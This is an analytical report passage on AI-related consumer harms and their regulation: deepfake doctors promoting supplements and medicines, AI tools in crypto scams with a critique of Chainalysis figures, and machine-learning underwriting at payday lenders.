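The clearest injuries connected with a brand that used AI avatars were caused by contamination rather than by the advertising. In February 2026 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued recall notices for Rosabella's moringa capsules, after investigators linked them to an outbreak of drug-resistant *Salmonella* that put several people in hospital. The advertising may have exposed more people to the contaminated capsules, but nobody has estimated how many. Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck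 driver with autoimmune disease, bought the capsules after seeing advertisements on Facebook. She had no symptoms of *Salmonella*, but her existing health problems got worse, and she told the *New York Times* that she didn't know how anyone could prove the cause.

Patients abandoning treatment may be the more serious harm. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) describes a deepfake in which Jonathan Shaw, an Australian diabetes specialist, appeared to call doctors idiots for still prescribing metformin, the standard drug. His institute received dozens of calls, and many of his own patients had seen the video. It is not known whether any of them stopped taking the drug. In Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that deepfakes of doctors are probably more common than reports suggest because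 people are embarrassed by them.

### The same fakes sell medicines

Many fake doctors are used to sell products that fall under the 1994 Act, but similar fakes are also used to sell products that the law regulates much more strictly. This weakens the case that the Act's light rules explain the fake doctors.

In Belgium, the university hospital UZ Gent warned of fake videos of its doctors promoting medicines, and UZ Leuven had already issued a similar warning. CaraComp's *That Doctor Selling You a Miracle Pill Online?* (2026) reports that a physician's relative believed one of the fakes. CaraComp sells face-comparison software and benefits from alarm about deepfakes, but its account draws on the hospital's press release. In New Zealand, a fake television interview showed the eye specialist Divya Perumal promoting a product that supposedly reversed glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. Perumal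 tried to report it to Meta, but the form required a web address, which the paid advertisement didn't have. Canadian physicians have described similar advertisements for bogus cures. *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reports that there is still no clear way to get the videos taken down.

In the United States, a scammer made the endocrinologist Robert Lustig appear to endorse an unapproved liquid weight-loss medicine, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor deepfakes are surging on social media*. Beth Holland, who has a chronic condition called lipedema, paid $300 for a useless cream after seeing a deepfake of her own doctor. Her credit card company refunded the money as fraud. Some sellers of medicines are identifiable businesses. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* quotes the newspaper's finding that Medvi, a telehealth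 company that sells weight-loss drugs, had used AI-made advertisements and before-and-after photographs with altered faces.

In the United States, a product sold as a treatment for glaucoma or a cure for kidney disease is legally a drug, even if it is labelled a supplement, and selling it without approval is already an offence. Requiring approval for all supplements would change nothing for these sellers, who already ignore the approval rule for drugs. They can ignore it because they are unlikely to be caught, for reasons largely unrelated to the 1994 Act.

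The investigations into fake doctors do not report any licensed drug maker using one. Whether medicines count as a closely overseen sector therefore depends on which sellers the sector includes. The contrast with supplements is large if it includes only companies with approved products, but much of the contrast disappears if it includes everyone who sells something as a medicine. Researchers need to define the sector before they count cases, because moving the fraudsters from one group to the other could reverse the result.

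The 1994 Act probably does affect how supplements are sold. A registered brand that pays commission can sell a supplement openly on Amazon, whereas a seller of unapproved drugs usually needs a website that it can abandon. Light regulation therefore gives creators many lawful, high-margin products to promote. But the Chinese agency also makes AI videos for toys and electronics, which suggests that cheap video and commission explain part of the pattern.

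European experience also suggests that the problem is enforcement. Spain forbids both posing as a doctor and using a doctor's testimonial for such products, yet Maldita.es found many Spanish-language accounts that do both. This evidence is limited, since most Spanish speakers live in the Americas and the counts are not broken down by country. The counts therefore cannot show whether Spain has fewer of these advertisements per person than Mexico or the United States.

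The dates also don't show that supplements came first. The security company Bitdefender found over 1,000 deepfake health videos promoting more than 40 supplements on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024. By July, *The BMJ* had reported deepfakes of British television doctors selling supposed remedies for high blood pressure and diabetes. Two months between publications is too short to establish an order, especially as nobody searched for both kinds of product in the same way.

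On the evidence so far, weak enforcement of advertising law explains the fake doctors better than weak supplement law does. A provisional use of the six-item scorecard supports this. AI-made testimonials for supplements in the United States score 0 for approval, because a seller can publish them without telling any authority. They score 1 for the duty to report harm, because it covers only serious reactions to the product. Customers can sue as a group under many state laws, but a lawsuit is of little use against an anonymous company. The number of inspectors per firm is left blank because nobody knows how many firms there are. A fake doctor selling an unapproved medicine would score about the same, since most of the items concern the advertisement and the seller.

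### What the industry and the authorities have done

The Natural Products Association, a supplement trade group, rejects the idea that the industry is barely regulated. Its *FDA oversight of dietary supplements* argues that FDA rules cover manufacturing and labelling and that comparisons with drugs are misleading. The point about manufacturing is fair, but those rules do not govern who appears in an advertisement.

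Trade groups disagree about whether companies should have to tell the FDA what they sell. The Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026 would require companies to submit product names, ingredients and labels for a public database. The Council for Responsible Nutrition supports the bill and stresses that it would not introduce approval before sale. The NutraIngredients opinion article *Senator Durbin’s mandatory listing proposal is anti-MAHA* (2026) calls the bill a "Trojan horse" that would undermine the 1994 Act. MAHA stands for "Make America Healthy Again", the health movement allied with the Trump administration. NutraIngredients (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in July.

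Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, notes that the duty to list would fall on the company named on the label. The FDA could then trace an advertised product to a company, which would help with brands such as Modern Antidote. The listing requirement would do little about independent creators, and fraudsters would not list their products.

New York was the first state to require advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", under a law due to take effect in June 2026. The people who make the advertisement are responsible for the disclosure, and Silvestrini said he was working with lawyers to comply. When he spoke, it was unclear whether an executive order signed by President Trump would override such state laws. MediaPost reported that the National Advertising Division issued its warning about avatars in response to the *New York Times* investigation. The division's decisions are not legally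 binding, and it can do little about a seller it cannot identify.

In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed banning deceptive impersonation of physicians, removing fakes quickly and banning AI-made content that uses professional titles. The last measure would cover invented doctors, who have no real person to complain on their behalf. Courts can already help some real doctors. In October the Delhi High Court permanently barred social media accounts from using the likeness of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty to promote fake cures. An earlier order in the case had required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose who ran the accounts.

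## Crypto: AI in investment and impersonation scams

Beth Holland, the patient fooled by a deepfake of her doctor, got her money back because she had paid by credit card. If she had paid in cryptocurrency, no card company could have refunded her. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital tokens that people can send to one another without a bank. A shared public record, the blockchain, lists every transfer. In 2025 people reported losing $11.4 billion in cases involving cryptocurrency, more than half of all losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers internet crime complaints.

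### What makes crypto hard to police

Once the network confirms a crypto transfer, usually only the recipient can send the money back. The recipient holds it in a wallet, which anyone can create in seconds without giving a name. The blockchain shows that money moved between two wallets but not who owns them. Investigators mostly learn names from exchanges, the businesses that swap crypto for ordinary money, because most large countries require exchanges to check their customers' identities. AI has made these checks less reliable. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), by the crypto-tracing company TRM Labs, describes criminals who buy AI-generated identity documents and use deepfakes to pass video checks.

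The public record also helps investigators. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), the head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, another tracing company, told a US Senate committee that crypto should put fraudsters at a disadvantage, because investigators can follow the payments and freeze many of the assets. But she said that exchanges that suspect a scam lack a legal basis to hold a customer's money, and that customers usually pay even after a warning.

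In a typical investment scam, according to the FBI, the scammer makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, and then moves the conversation to a messaging service. After gaining the victim's trust, the scammer recommends a fake trading platform, which shows invented profits and may offer loans so that the victim invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammer charges supposed taxes and fees and then disappears. This is called pig butchering, because the scammer fattens the victim first. Burns Koven (2025) told a House committee that this kind of scam is almost exclusively associated with crypto.

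Generative AI can write scam messages in the victim's language and change the scammer's face on a video call. Impersonation scams, in which the criminal poses as a real company or agency, use similar tools. Chainalysis found that impersonation scams grew by 1,400 percent in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

### The law in the United States and the European Union

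Several US agencies share responsibility for crypto. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees tokens that count as securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can pursue fraud involving other tokens, such as bitcoin, but does not generally supervise the platforms that sell them. Exchanges must also register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and most states require a licence.

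Congress has passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025. It covers stablecoins, tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar. Issuers must hold reserves and be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it. The Act takes effect by January 2027, and regulators were still implementing it a year after it passed, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

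A broader bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, would divide supervision of the market between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it 294 to 134, according to Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025). Senate Republicans merged two committee versions in July 2026 and added provisions on law enforcement and investor protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). A Senate vote in September advanced the bill but did not make it law, according to The News International's *US Senate advances landmark crypto bill to set new digital asset boundaries* (2026).

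The European Union already has a single set of crypto rules, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied in full since December 30, 2024. The last grace period for existing firms ended on July 1, 2026. A crypto firm needs authorisation from one member state and can then serve customers in all of them. Its marketing must be fair, clear and not misleading. A separate regulation requires exchanges to send the payer's and recipient's details with a transfer. The main rules do not cover services that run without any intermediary, or foreign firms that customers approach entirely on their own initiative.

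Running a fake trading platform is still fraud, which is a crime in both places, and a scammer will not apply for a licence. On the six-item scorecard, AI-run investment scams in the United States provisionally score 1 for approval, because a platform that handles customers' crypto must register, and 1 for AI-specific rules, because FinCEN has issued an alert about deepfakes. The number of inspectors per firm stays blank, for the same reason as with supplements.

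### The Chainalysis study

In January 2026, Chainalysis estimated that scammers had received at least $14 billion in crypto during 2025. It expects the total to pass $17 billion as it identifies more of their wallets. Such revisions can be large. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) raised the company's estimate of all illicit crypto payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. TRM Labs puts scams in 2025 at $35 billion, about twice the total Chainalysis expects. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) explains that tracing companies report only what they can prove with near certainty, so their totals tend to be too low. The two companies probably define or detect scams differently, since this caution doesn't explain the large gap between their totals.

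To study the role of AI in scams, Chainalysis looked for payments from scammers' wallets to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Many of these sellers do business on the messaging app Telegram. The company then compared scam operations that had paid these sellers with those that had no visible link to one.

| Measure | Linked to an AI seller | No visible link | Ratio |
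|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven concludes that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once and probably makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first idea better. Linked operations earn about nine times as much per day but also receive about nine times as many transfers, so the amount per transfer seems about the same. This calculation is rough because one figure is a median and the other is an average. AI could still persuade more people to pay, but these figures don't suggest that it gets them to send more at a time.

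At $518 a day, an operation would need almost four years to earn $719,000. Unless scams commonly last that long, a few very large operations must be pulling the average up.

Chainalysis also found that the average payment to a scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. According to Investment Executive, the company thinks the increase indicates better targeting of victims and attributes it partly to AI. But total revenue grew much less. If scams took in about $12 billion in 2024 and $17 billion in 2025, and the averages cover the same payments as these totals, the number of payments fell from about 15 million to 6 million. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with AI mainly helping scammers reach more people. The average might also have risen because small scams disappeared or Chainalysis detected fewer of them.

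### Does AI explain the difference?

Large operations can afford more tools, so they may have been earning more before they bought AI. The study's results for other purchases support this. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake websites and messages, took in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. The accounts alone are very unlikely to explain such a large difference. Buying from these sellers is more likely a sign of a large, professional operation, and the same may be true of buying AI.

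The size of a scam operation also affects whether Chainalysis can link it to an AI seller. An operation that makes thousands of payments is more likely to make at least one that the company can trace. Small operations that use the same tools may appear to have no link.

Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, as Burns Koven acknowledges, and a free chatbot leaves no payment to trace. The group without a visible link therefore includes some AI users. If they were otherwise typical of the group, including them would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. But scammers who buy AI with a credit card may differ in other ways from those who buy it with crypto on Telegram, so the direction of the error is unclear.

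Estimates of AI's share of crypto scams also depend on what counts as an AI scam. Jakobson's *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* reports an earlier Chainalysis estimate that 60 percent of the money sent to scam wallets went to scammers who used AI. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints that mention AI account for only 6 percent of crypto losses.

Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tracing software and an AI product, Alterya, that detects scams. In the same testimony, Burns Koven recommended that Congress direct regulators to encourage the use of such technology, and named Alterya as an example. The figures may still be right, but independent researchers would need access to the underlying wallet data to check them.

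A better study would follow the same operations over time. Researchers would record what each one earned before and after its first AI purchase, and compare it with operations of the same type, age and size that bought AI only later. The estimated effect would be

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A is the daily revenue of the buyers, B is that of the operations that had not yet bought, and 1 and 2 are the periods before and after the purchase. Suppose, with invented figures, that the buyers go from $2,000 to $3,000 a day and the others from $2,000 to $2,600. The effect is then $400 a day, because $600 of the buyers' growth would have happened anyway.

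The two groups should also have been growing at the same rate before the purchase, because operations that were already expanding might have bought AI as they grew. Repeating the analysis for an ordinary purchase, such as web hosting, would help to check this. If hosting appeared to raise revenue as much as AI did, the method would be picking up existing growth rather than the effect of AI. Police could help by sharing records from seized computers, which would reveal AI use that does not appear on the blockchain.

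Studying what happens when an AI seller suddenly goes out of business would be even more convincing, because scammers do not choose the timing. Such cases may be hard to find. When Telegram removed some accounts of Huione, a marketplace where scammers bought tools and laundering services, the sellers moved to other platforms and continued with little interruption.

### Scam compounds

The FBI attributes most crypto investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to carry them out. Burns Koven estimates that hundreds of thousands of these people work in guarded compounds. Chainalysis traced a ransom payment for one captive at KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that had received hundreds of millions of dollars, including proceeds from scams.

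The timing of payments is indirect evidence of the region's importance. Since about 2022, payments to pig-butchering scams have fallen during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, even after Chainalysis adjusted for trends and seasonal patterns. This suggests that many of the people involved observe the holiday, although it cannot show which country they are in.

Kidnapping and fraud are crimes in Myanmar and Cambodia, but the authorities there have often failed to enforce the law against the compounds. The compounds depend on this weak local enforcement rather than on a gap in crypto law. A measure of oversight for the American crypto market would not capture this weakness, since the victim may live in Ohio and use a properly registered exchange.

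Foreign governments have had some success against scam operations. In October 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, for allegedly overseeing forced-labour compounds. They also moved to seize more than $15 billion. FinCEN has cut Huione off from the US financial system. According to Burns Koven, scammers launder most of their proceeds through foreign businesses, which she takes as a sign that US rules against money laundering work. But she also reports that money from crypto cash machines in the United States often flows to laundering networks linked to Southeast Asia.

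The size of these networks is uncertain. A Senate Banking Committee advisory cites a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese laundering networks processed over $16 billion in 2025, and a TRM Labs estimate of over $100 billion.

AI could let scammers operate from almost anywhere. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that investment and romance scams used to need trained staff who could keep up a conversation for weeks, which limited how many victims a network could handle. TRM Labs says AI chat now conducts some of these conversations and keeps a profile of each victim. If AI replaces enough workers, scammers will have less need for compounds. No figures yet show that compounds hold fewer captives as a result.

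### False claims of AI trading

Some scams use AI only as a selling point. They offer a trading robot that supposedly earns steady profits but may not exist. TRM Labs found that 17 percent of crypto scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products. Only fake foreign-exchange schemes and fake exchanges were more common.

A scam that makes false claims about a nonexistent AI system is not an AI incident, because no AI contributed to the harm. It does count if the scammers also used a deepfake to advertise it. A database that records every scam with "AI" in its description will therefore overstate the harm AI has done.

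This method also worked on investors before today's chatbots were available. Mirror Trading International, a South African business, told investors that an automated system traded for them. According to the CFTC, the company took in bitcoin worth over $1.7 billion between 2018 and 2021.

Companies under closer supervision have made false claims too. In March 2024 two registered investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misled people about their use of AI. Registration did not prevent the false claims, but it made the companies much easier to hold accountable than an anonymous website, because the SEC knew who they were and could fine them.

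### Crypto and ordinary banks

The table below uses the FBI's figures to compare crypto cases with all others. The last column subtracts the crypto cases from the total. Analysts mark a complaint as AI-related when the person filing it mentions AI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Crypto involved | No crypto involved |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 181,565 | 827,032 |
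| AI-related complaints | 7,623 (4.2%) | 14,741 (1.8%) |
| All losses | $11.37 billion | $9.51 billion |
| AI-related losses | $659 million (5.8%) | $235 million (2.5%) |

AI comes up about 2.4 times as often in crypto cases, by both complaints and dollars. This supports the concentration claim, but differences in what victims notice and report could also explain it. A victim who lost money to an "AI trading" platform will naturally mention AI, whereas an accountant who paid a false invoice may never learn that a chatbot wrote the email. TRM Labs found that about half of the growth in mentions of AI in its own scam reports came from victims who had used tools such as ChatGPT to investigate the scam. The FBI's count may include some of these victims and leave out many who never noticed the AI.

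The type of crime matters as well. AI appears in 6 percent of investment complaints, a higher share than in crypto cases generally. Adams and Reese, a law firm, gives the FBI's count of crypto investment complaints as 61,559, or 84 percent of all investment complaints. To separate the effect of crypto from that of the type of crime, the FBI would have to publish AI-related figures for investment scams with and without crypto.

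Fraud through ordinary banks is also very large. Businesses lost $3 billion in 2025 to criminals who took over or imitated work email accounts, often to request a wire transfer. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of that, or 1 percent. The FTC, which collects its own reports from consumers, ranks bank payments above crypto by total losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The two agencies receive different complaints and classify them differently. Someone who wires money to an exchange, buys bitcoin and sends it to a scammer has used both a bank and crypto.

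Crypto is more central to some scams than to others. Crypto investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses recorded by the FBI, and the promise of crypto profits helped attract those victims. The remaining $4.1 billion includes many cases in which crypto was only the means of payment, such as when a scammer posing as a government official demands bitcoin. Even in investment scams, the deception usually starts outside crypto. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which compares 2025 with 2020, identifies social media as a favourite of scammers. Fortune (2026) reports that criminals also use crypto to buy their supplies. The group that sent fake E-ZPass road-toll messages to millions of Americans used phishing software from a seller that accepts crypto.

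Some of the earliest known cases of AI impersonation involved banks rather than crypto. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes reported that criminals had apparently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British energy company to send €220,000 to a bank account in Hungary. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues and then transferred about $25 million to local bank accounts. These cases became public partly because companies report large losses to insurers and the police, so they don't prove that AI impersonation reached banks before crypto, but they show that closely supervised banks were not protected from it when it was new.

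## Payday lending: automated decisions about people short of money

Payday lenders are usually licensed companies, unlike the sellers behind fake doctors and fake trading platforms, many of whom are hard to identify. The AI that matters most to payday borrowers is a predictive model they never see. A payday loan is a short-term loan, often for $500 or less, that falls due on the borrower's next payday. The borrower typically gives the lender access to a bank account or writes a post-dated check, according to *We've proposed a rule to protect consumers from payday debt traps* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal agency for consumer lending in the United States.

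### What a loan costs

Lenders charge a fee for each $100 borrowed, commonly $15. For a two-week loan, the annual percentage rate (APR) is

APR = (15 / 100) × (365 / 14) = 3.91, or about 391%

A borrower who takes $300 therefore repays $345. Someone who cannot repay may be able to roll the loan over, paying only the $45 fee to extend it for another two weeks. One rollover brings the cost to $90 for four weeks, according to the CFPB's *What are the costs and fees for a payday loan?* After seven such fees, the borrower has paid $315, more than the original loan, and still owes $300.

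Borrowers took out another loan within a month after more than four in five single-payment loans, according to research published with the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Proposes Rule to End Payday Debt Traps* in 2016. One in five sequences of payday loans ended in default.

### Who oversees the lenders

Federal law does not let the CFPB cap interest rates, so states decide whether to limit the price of payday loans. They also license the lenders. Some states cap the annual rate at around 36 percent. At that rate, a two-week loan of $300 earns the lender about $4, so the cap effectively bans payday loans, although some lenders avoid it by partnering with banks or using tribal status.

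The CFPB's main 2017 rule for these loans had two parts. One required lenders to check that borrowers could afford to repay, and the agency rescinded it in 2020. The other, which survives, stops a lender from trying to withdraw money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts in a row, unless the borrower agrees again. Two days before lenders had to start complying, the agency announced that it "will not prioritize enforcement or supervision actions" on the rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB will not enforce small-dollar rule* (2025). It said it wanted to focus on more pressing threats, including those to veterans and small businesses. Lauren Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center called the decision "outrageous" in CU Times' *CFPB Pulls Back on Payday Loan Rule Enforcement* (2025).

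In July 2026 the CFPB confirmed that it would propose changes to what remains of its payday lending rule. The agency classes the plan as deregulatory, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (2026).

The agency's future is also uncertain. The Trump administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of its staff and later about two-thirds. An appeals court blocked the second plan in June 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). The next month a judge approved an agreement between the agency and its union that suspends mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). On September 17 a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to advance the nominee, Capital One executive Brian Johnson,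 who would decide whether to go ahead with the cuts (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

States have remained active. The law firm Goodwin's *Payday and Small-Dollar Lending* (2026) reports that attorneys general and state banking regulators coordinated their work on small loans and debt collection in 2025. Oversight of the same loan therefore varies widely by state.

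The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a general credit law, forbids discrimination whether a person or a model makes the decision, and it requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. Brennen and colleagues cite 2023 CFPB guidance that this duty has "no special exemption for artificial intelligence." Illinois goes further and bars credit scoring that assigns risk to a borrower's race or ZIP code.

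On the six-item scorecard, automated approval of payday loans in the United States provisionally scores 1 for approval before sale, because most states that allow the loans require a licence. It scores 1 for AI-specific rules because of the 2023 guidance. It scores 0 for the right to sue wherever the contract requires private arbitration, as many contracts do.

In the United Kingdom, a national regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has capped the price of payday loans since January 2015. Interest and fees cannot exceed 0.8 percent of the loan per day, and total charges cannot exceed the amount borrowed. A two-week loan of £300 can cost at most £33.60, and no borrower can pay more than £600 in total on that loan. Lenders may roll a loan over only twice. The daily limit makes a single loan only about a quarter cheaper than it would be at the typical American fee, so the limit on total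 charges matters more to people who struggle to repay.

### Where AI enters

AI could affect payday borrowers before they apply. A lender could use a model to choose who sees an advertisement, or which applications to buy from the websites that collect them. Consumer advocates fear that lenders will reach people just as they run short of money. Outsiders can't easily establish whether payday lenders do this with AI, because only the lender and the advertising platform know why a particular person saw an offer.

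Loan approval is the best-documented use of AI in consumer credit as a whole. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* lists assessing creditworthiness, setting prices, detecting fraud and giving financial advice among the tasks AI systems now handle. But the report covers the whole industry, and payday lenders generally don't have to publish which models they use.

Automated pricing in this sector is also more feared than documented. A lender that already charges the most its state allows cannot use a model to raise its fees, but it could use one to decide how much to lend or when to offer more. These choices affect how long a customer stays in debt.

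Badly timed withdrawals can harm borrowers even without AI. When a lender repeatedly tries to collect from an empty account, the borrower may have to pay a bank fee each time. A model that predicts when wages will arrive could prevent some of these fees, but it could also help the lender take the money before the borrower has paid the rent. The 2017 rule limits failed attempts, so a lender that used a model to withdraw only when the account held enough money would never reach the limit.

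Debt collectors can make many more calls with AI voices than with human staff. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that the existing law on robocalls applies to AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent. This may protect borrowers less than it seems to, because lenders can include the consent in the loan contract.

Cash-advance apps lend small sums against the next paycheck and often charge subscriptions, tips or express fees instead of interest. They rely on bank-account data to decide how much to advance. In January 2024 the FTC announced a $3 million settlement with one such app, FloatMe, which it accused of making baseless claims about algorithmic underwriting and discriminating against people who receive public assistance. Like the fake trading robots in crypto scams, the underwriting claims do not count as an AI incident.

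### What loan officers got wrong

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) is the strongest study of machine learning at a high-cost lender. It analysed 45,507 first-time applications to a British company with 24 branches, made between May 2012 and February 2015, almost all before the price cap. The average first loan was just under £300, at an interest rate of about 600 percent. After a month, customers in good standing could "top up" the loan to its original amount.

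The researchers wanted to know whether loan officers held some groups to a stricter standard. Answering this requires comparing the profits from people who only just qualify, because average profits may differ between groups for many other reasons. If officers are unbiased, these marginal customers should be equally profitable in every group. Gary Becker, the economist behind the deterrence model, proposed this test for discrimination.

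To find the marginal customers, Dobbie and colleagues used the fact that each branch assigned applicants to officers by blind rotation, within nationality. Some officers were more lenient than others, so chance alone decided whether a borderline applicant got a loan. The profit from a marginal customer is roughly

(average profit with lenient officer − average profit with strict officer) / (loan rate with lenient officer − loan rate with strict officer)

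Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of applicants assigned to lenient officers get loans, and the lender earns £220 per applicant. With strict officers, 70 percent get loans and the lender earns £190 per applicant. The extra customers who get loans under lenient officers are worth, on average, (220 − 190) / (0.80 − 0.70) = £300 each to the lender.

Marginal immigrant customers brought in £570 more than marginal native-born ones, nearly four times as much. Marginal older customers brought in £347 more than younger ones. The amounts brought in by marginal men and women did not differ significantly. The officers had therefore been turning away profitable immigrants and older people.

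Prejudice is an unlikely explanation, since the company usually matched immigrants with officers of the same background. Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to how the officers were paid. The officers' bonuses rose with the number of loans and fell with defaults in the first few months, but did not reward long-term profit. The officers showed no significant bias when it was measured by early default. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other customers of equal long-term value, possibly because they had less cash to absorb a sudden expense.

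The researchers then tested whether a model could do better. They started with the applicants approved by the most lenient officers and used different methods to choose which of them to reject. The table compares the results when each method raises the rejection rate by 8.5 percentage points.

| Who chooses the extra rejections | Profit per applicant | Early default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter loan officers | −£29 | −2.3 points |
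| Standard credit score | +£9 | −0.5 points |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | +£33 | −3.9 points |
| Model with all available data | +£38 | −4.8 points |

The model behind one column predicts long-term profit, and the model behind the other predicts early default. The officers were fairly good at avoiding default, which earned them their bonus, but worse than random selection at choosing profitable customers.

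If the profit model had made the marginal decisions, the lender would have earned an estimated £163 more per applicant, an increase of 61 percent. Across all applicants, the gain would have been £55, or 21 percent. These two estimates are less certain than the rest because they assume that the model correctly predicts profits from people who never received a loan. An earlier version by Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) put the gains at about 58 percent and over 30 percent. The lender did not adopt the model during the study.

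In June 2026 the CFPB told American lenders they must consider immigration status when assessing whether someone can repay, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Advises Lenders to Consider Applicants' Immigration Status* (2026). At the British lender, marginal immigrants were no more likely than marginal native-born customers to default on a first loan. That result covers people born abroad, whatever their legal status, so it is only indirect evidence about the American advice.

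### Why a fairer model can still do harm

The profit model would have approved more immigrants and older people, and Dobbie and colleagues found no sign that it was biased by nationality, age or gender. But much of the lender's long-term profit came from repeat borrowing. Repayment of the original loan explained only about 25 percent of the variation in profit between customers, while the number of top-ups explained 34 percent and the number of loans 41 percent.

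Three invented borrowers show why this matters. Each takes a $300 loan with a $45 fee every two weeks.

| Borrower | Fees paid | Repays the $300? | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on the first due date | $45 | Yes | $45 |
| Rolls over five times, then repays | $270 | Yes | $270 |
| Rolls over eight times, then defaults | $360 | No | $60 |

A loan officer who loses money on defaults prefers a borrower who repays on time to one who defaults. A model trained on long-term profit may rank them the other way round, because a borrower who renews a loan several times before defaulting can pay more in fees than the lender loses on the default. Such a model could treat every nationality and age group equally and still favour people who stay in debt.

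The study measures profit as everything a customer pays minus everything the lender hands over, so the lender's profit on a customer is also the net amount the loans cost that customer. A costly loan may still be worthwhile if it prevents an eviction or keeps a car on the road. Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot estimate whether borrowers would be better or worse off, and that the effects of high-cost credit are largely unknown.

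Anti-discrimination law is poorly suited to this problem. It protects people from unfair refusals and requires lenders to explain them, so it does little for a borrower who was accepted and then rolled the loan over five times. Predicted profit was also higher for applicants with more dependents, so a lender that used the same model to target its advertising might pursue parents and older people. The study did not examine this use.

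Price limits that don't mention AI can still change which borrowers a lender's model is built to find. Under the British limit on total charges, a lender could charge the third borrower no more than $300 in fees, so it would at best break even if the borrower never repaid the principal. But the limit resets with each new loan, so a lender still gains from finding people who repay and soon borrow again.

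### Little harm or little looking

There is little documented harm from AI at payday lenders. The best evidence is a simulation with data more than a decade old, and the FloatMe case concerned claims about an algorithm rather than harm caused by one. Payday lenders may have little need for AI, since a fixed fee and access to the borrower's account already produced the cycle of repeat loans that the CFPB described in 2016. Better predictions could help some customers by reducing defaults and failed withdrawals.

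It is also possible that nobody has looked hard enough. Borrowers don't see the model's score, arbitration keeps many disputes out of court, and lenders rarely share their records. Dobbie and colleagues could not name the company or publish its data. Federal scrutiny is shrinking too. The CFPB has said it will stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. It has also revised its equal-credit rule, effective July 21, 2026. The proposal covered "disparate impact", or harm to a protected group from a policy that appears neutral. A model that does not use race or nationality directly is most likely to discriminate in this way.

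In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest over allegations that its AI underwriting could disadvantage Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Counting such cases would make student lending look more dangerous than payday lending, but the difference may be due to where authorities investigated.

Weak scrutiny explains why evidence would be missing even if the harm were common, but it does not show that the harm exists. Several states already require lenders to enter every payday loan in a shared database. If those states also recorded when each lender introduced a model, regulators could check whether that lender's customers then borrowed more often or paid more in fees than customers of lenders without one.

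## Gambling: models that predict who will lose

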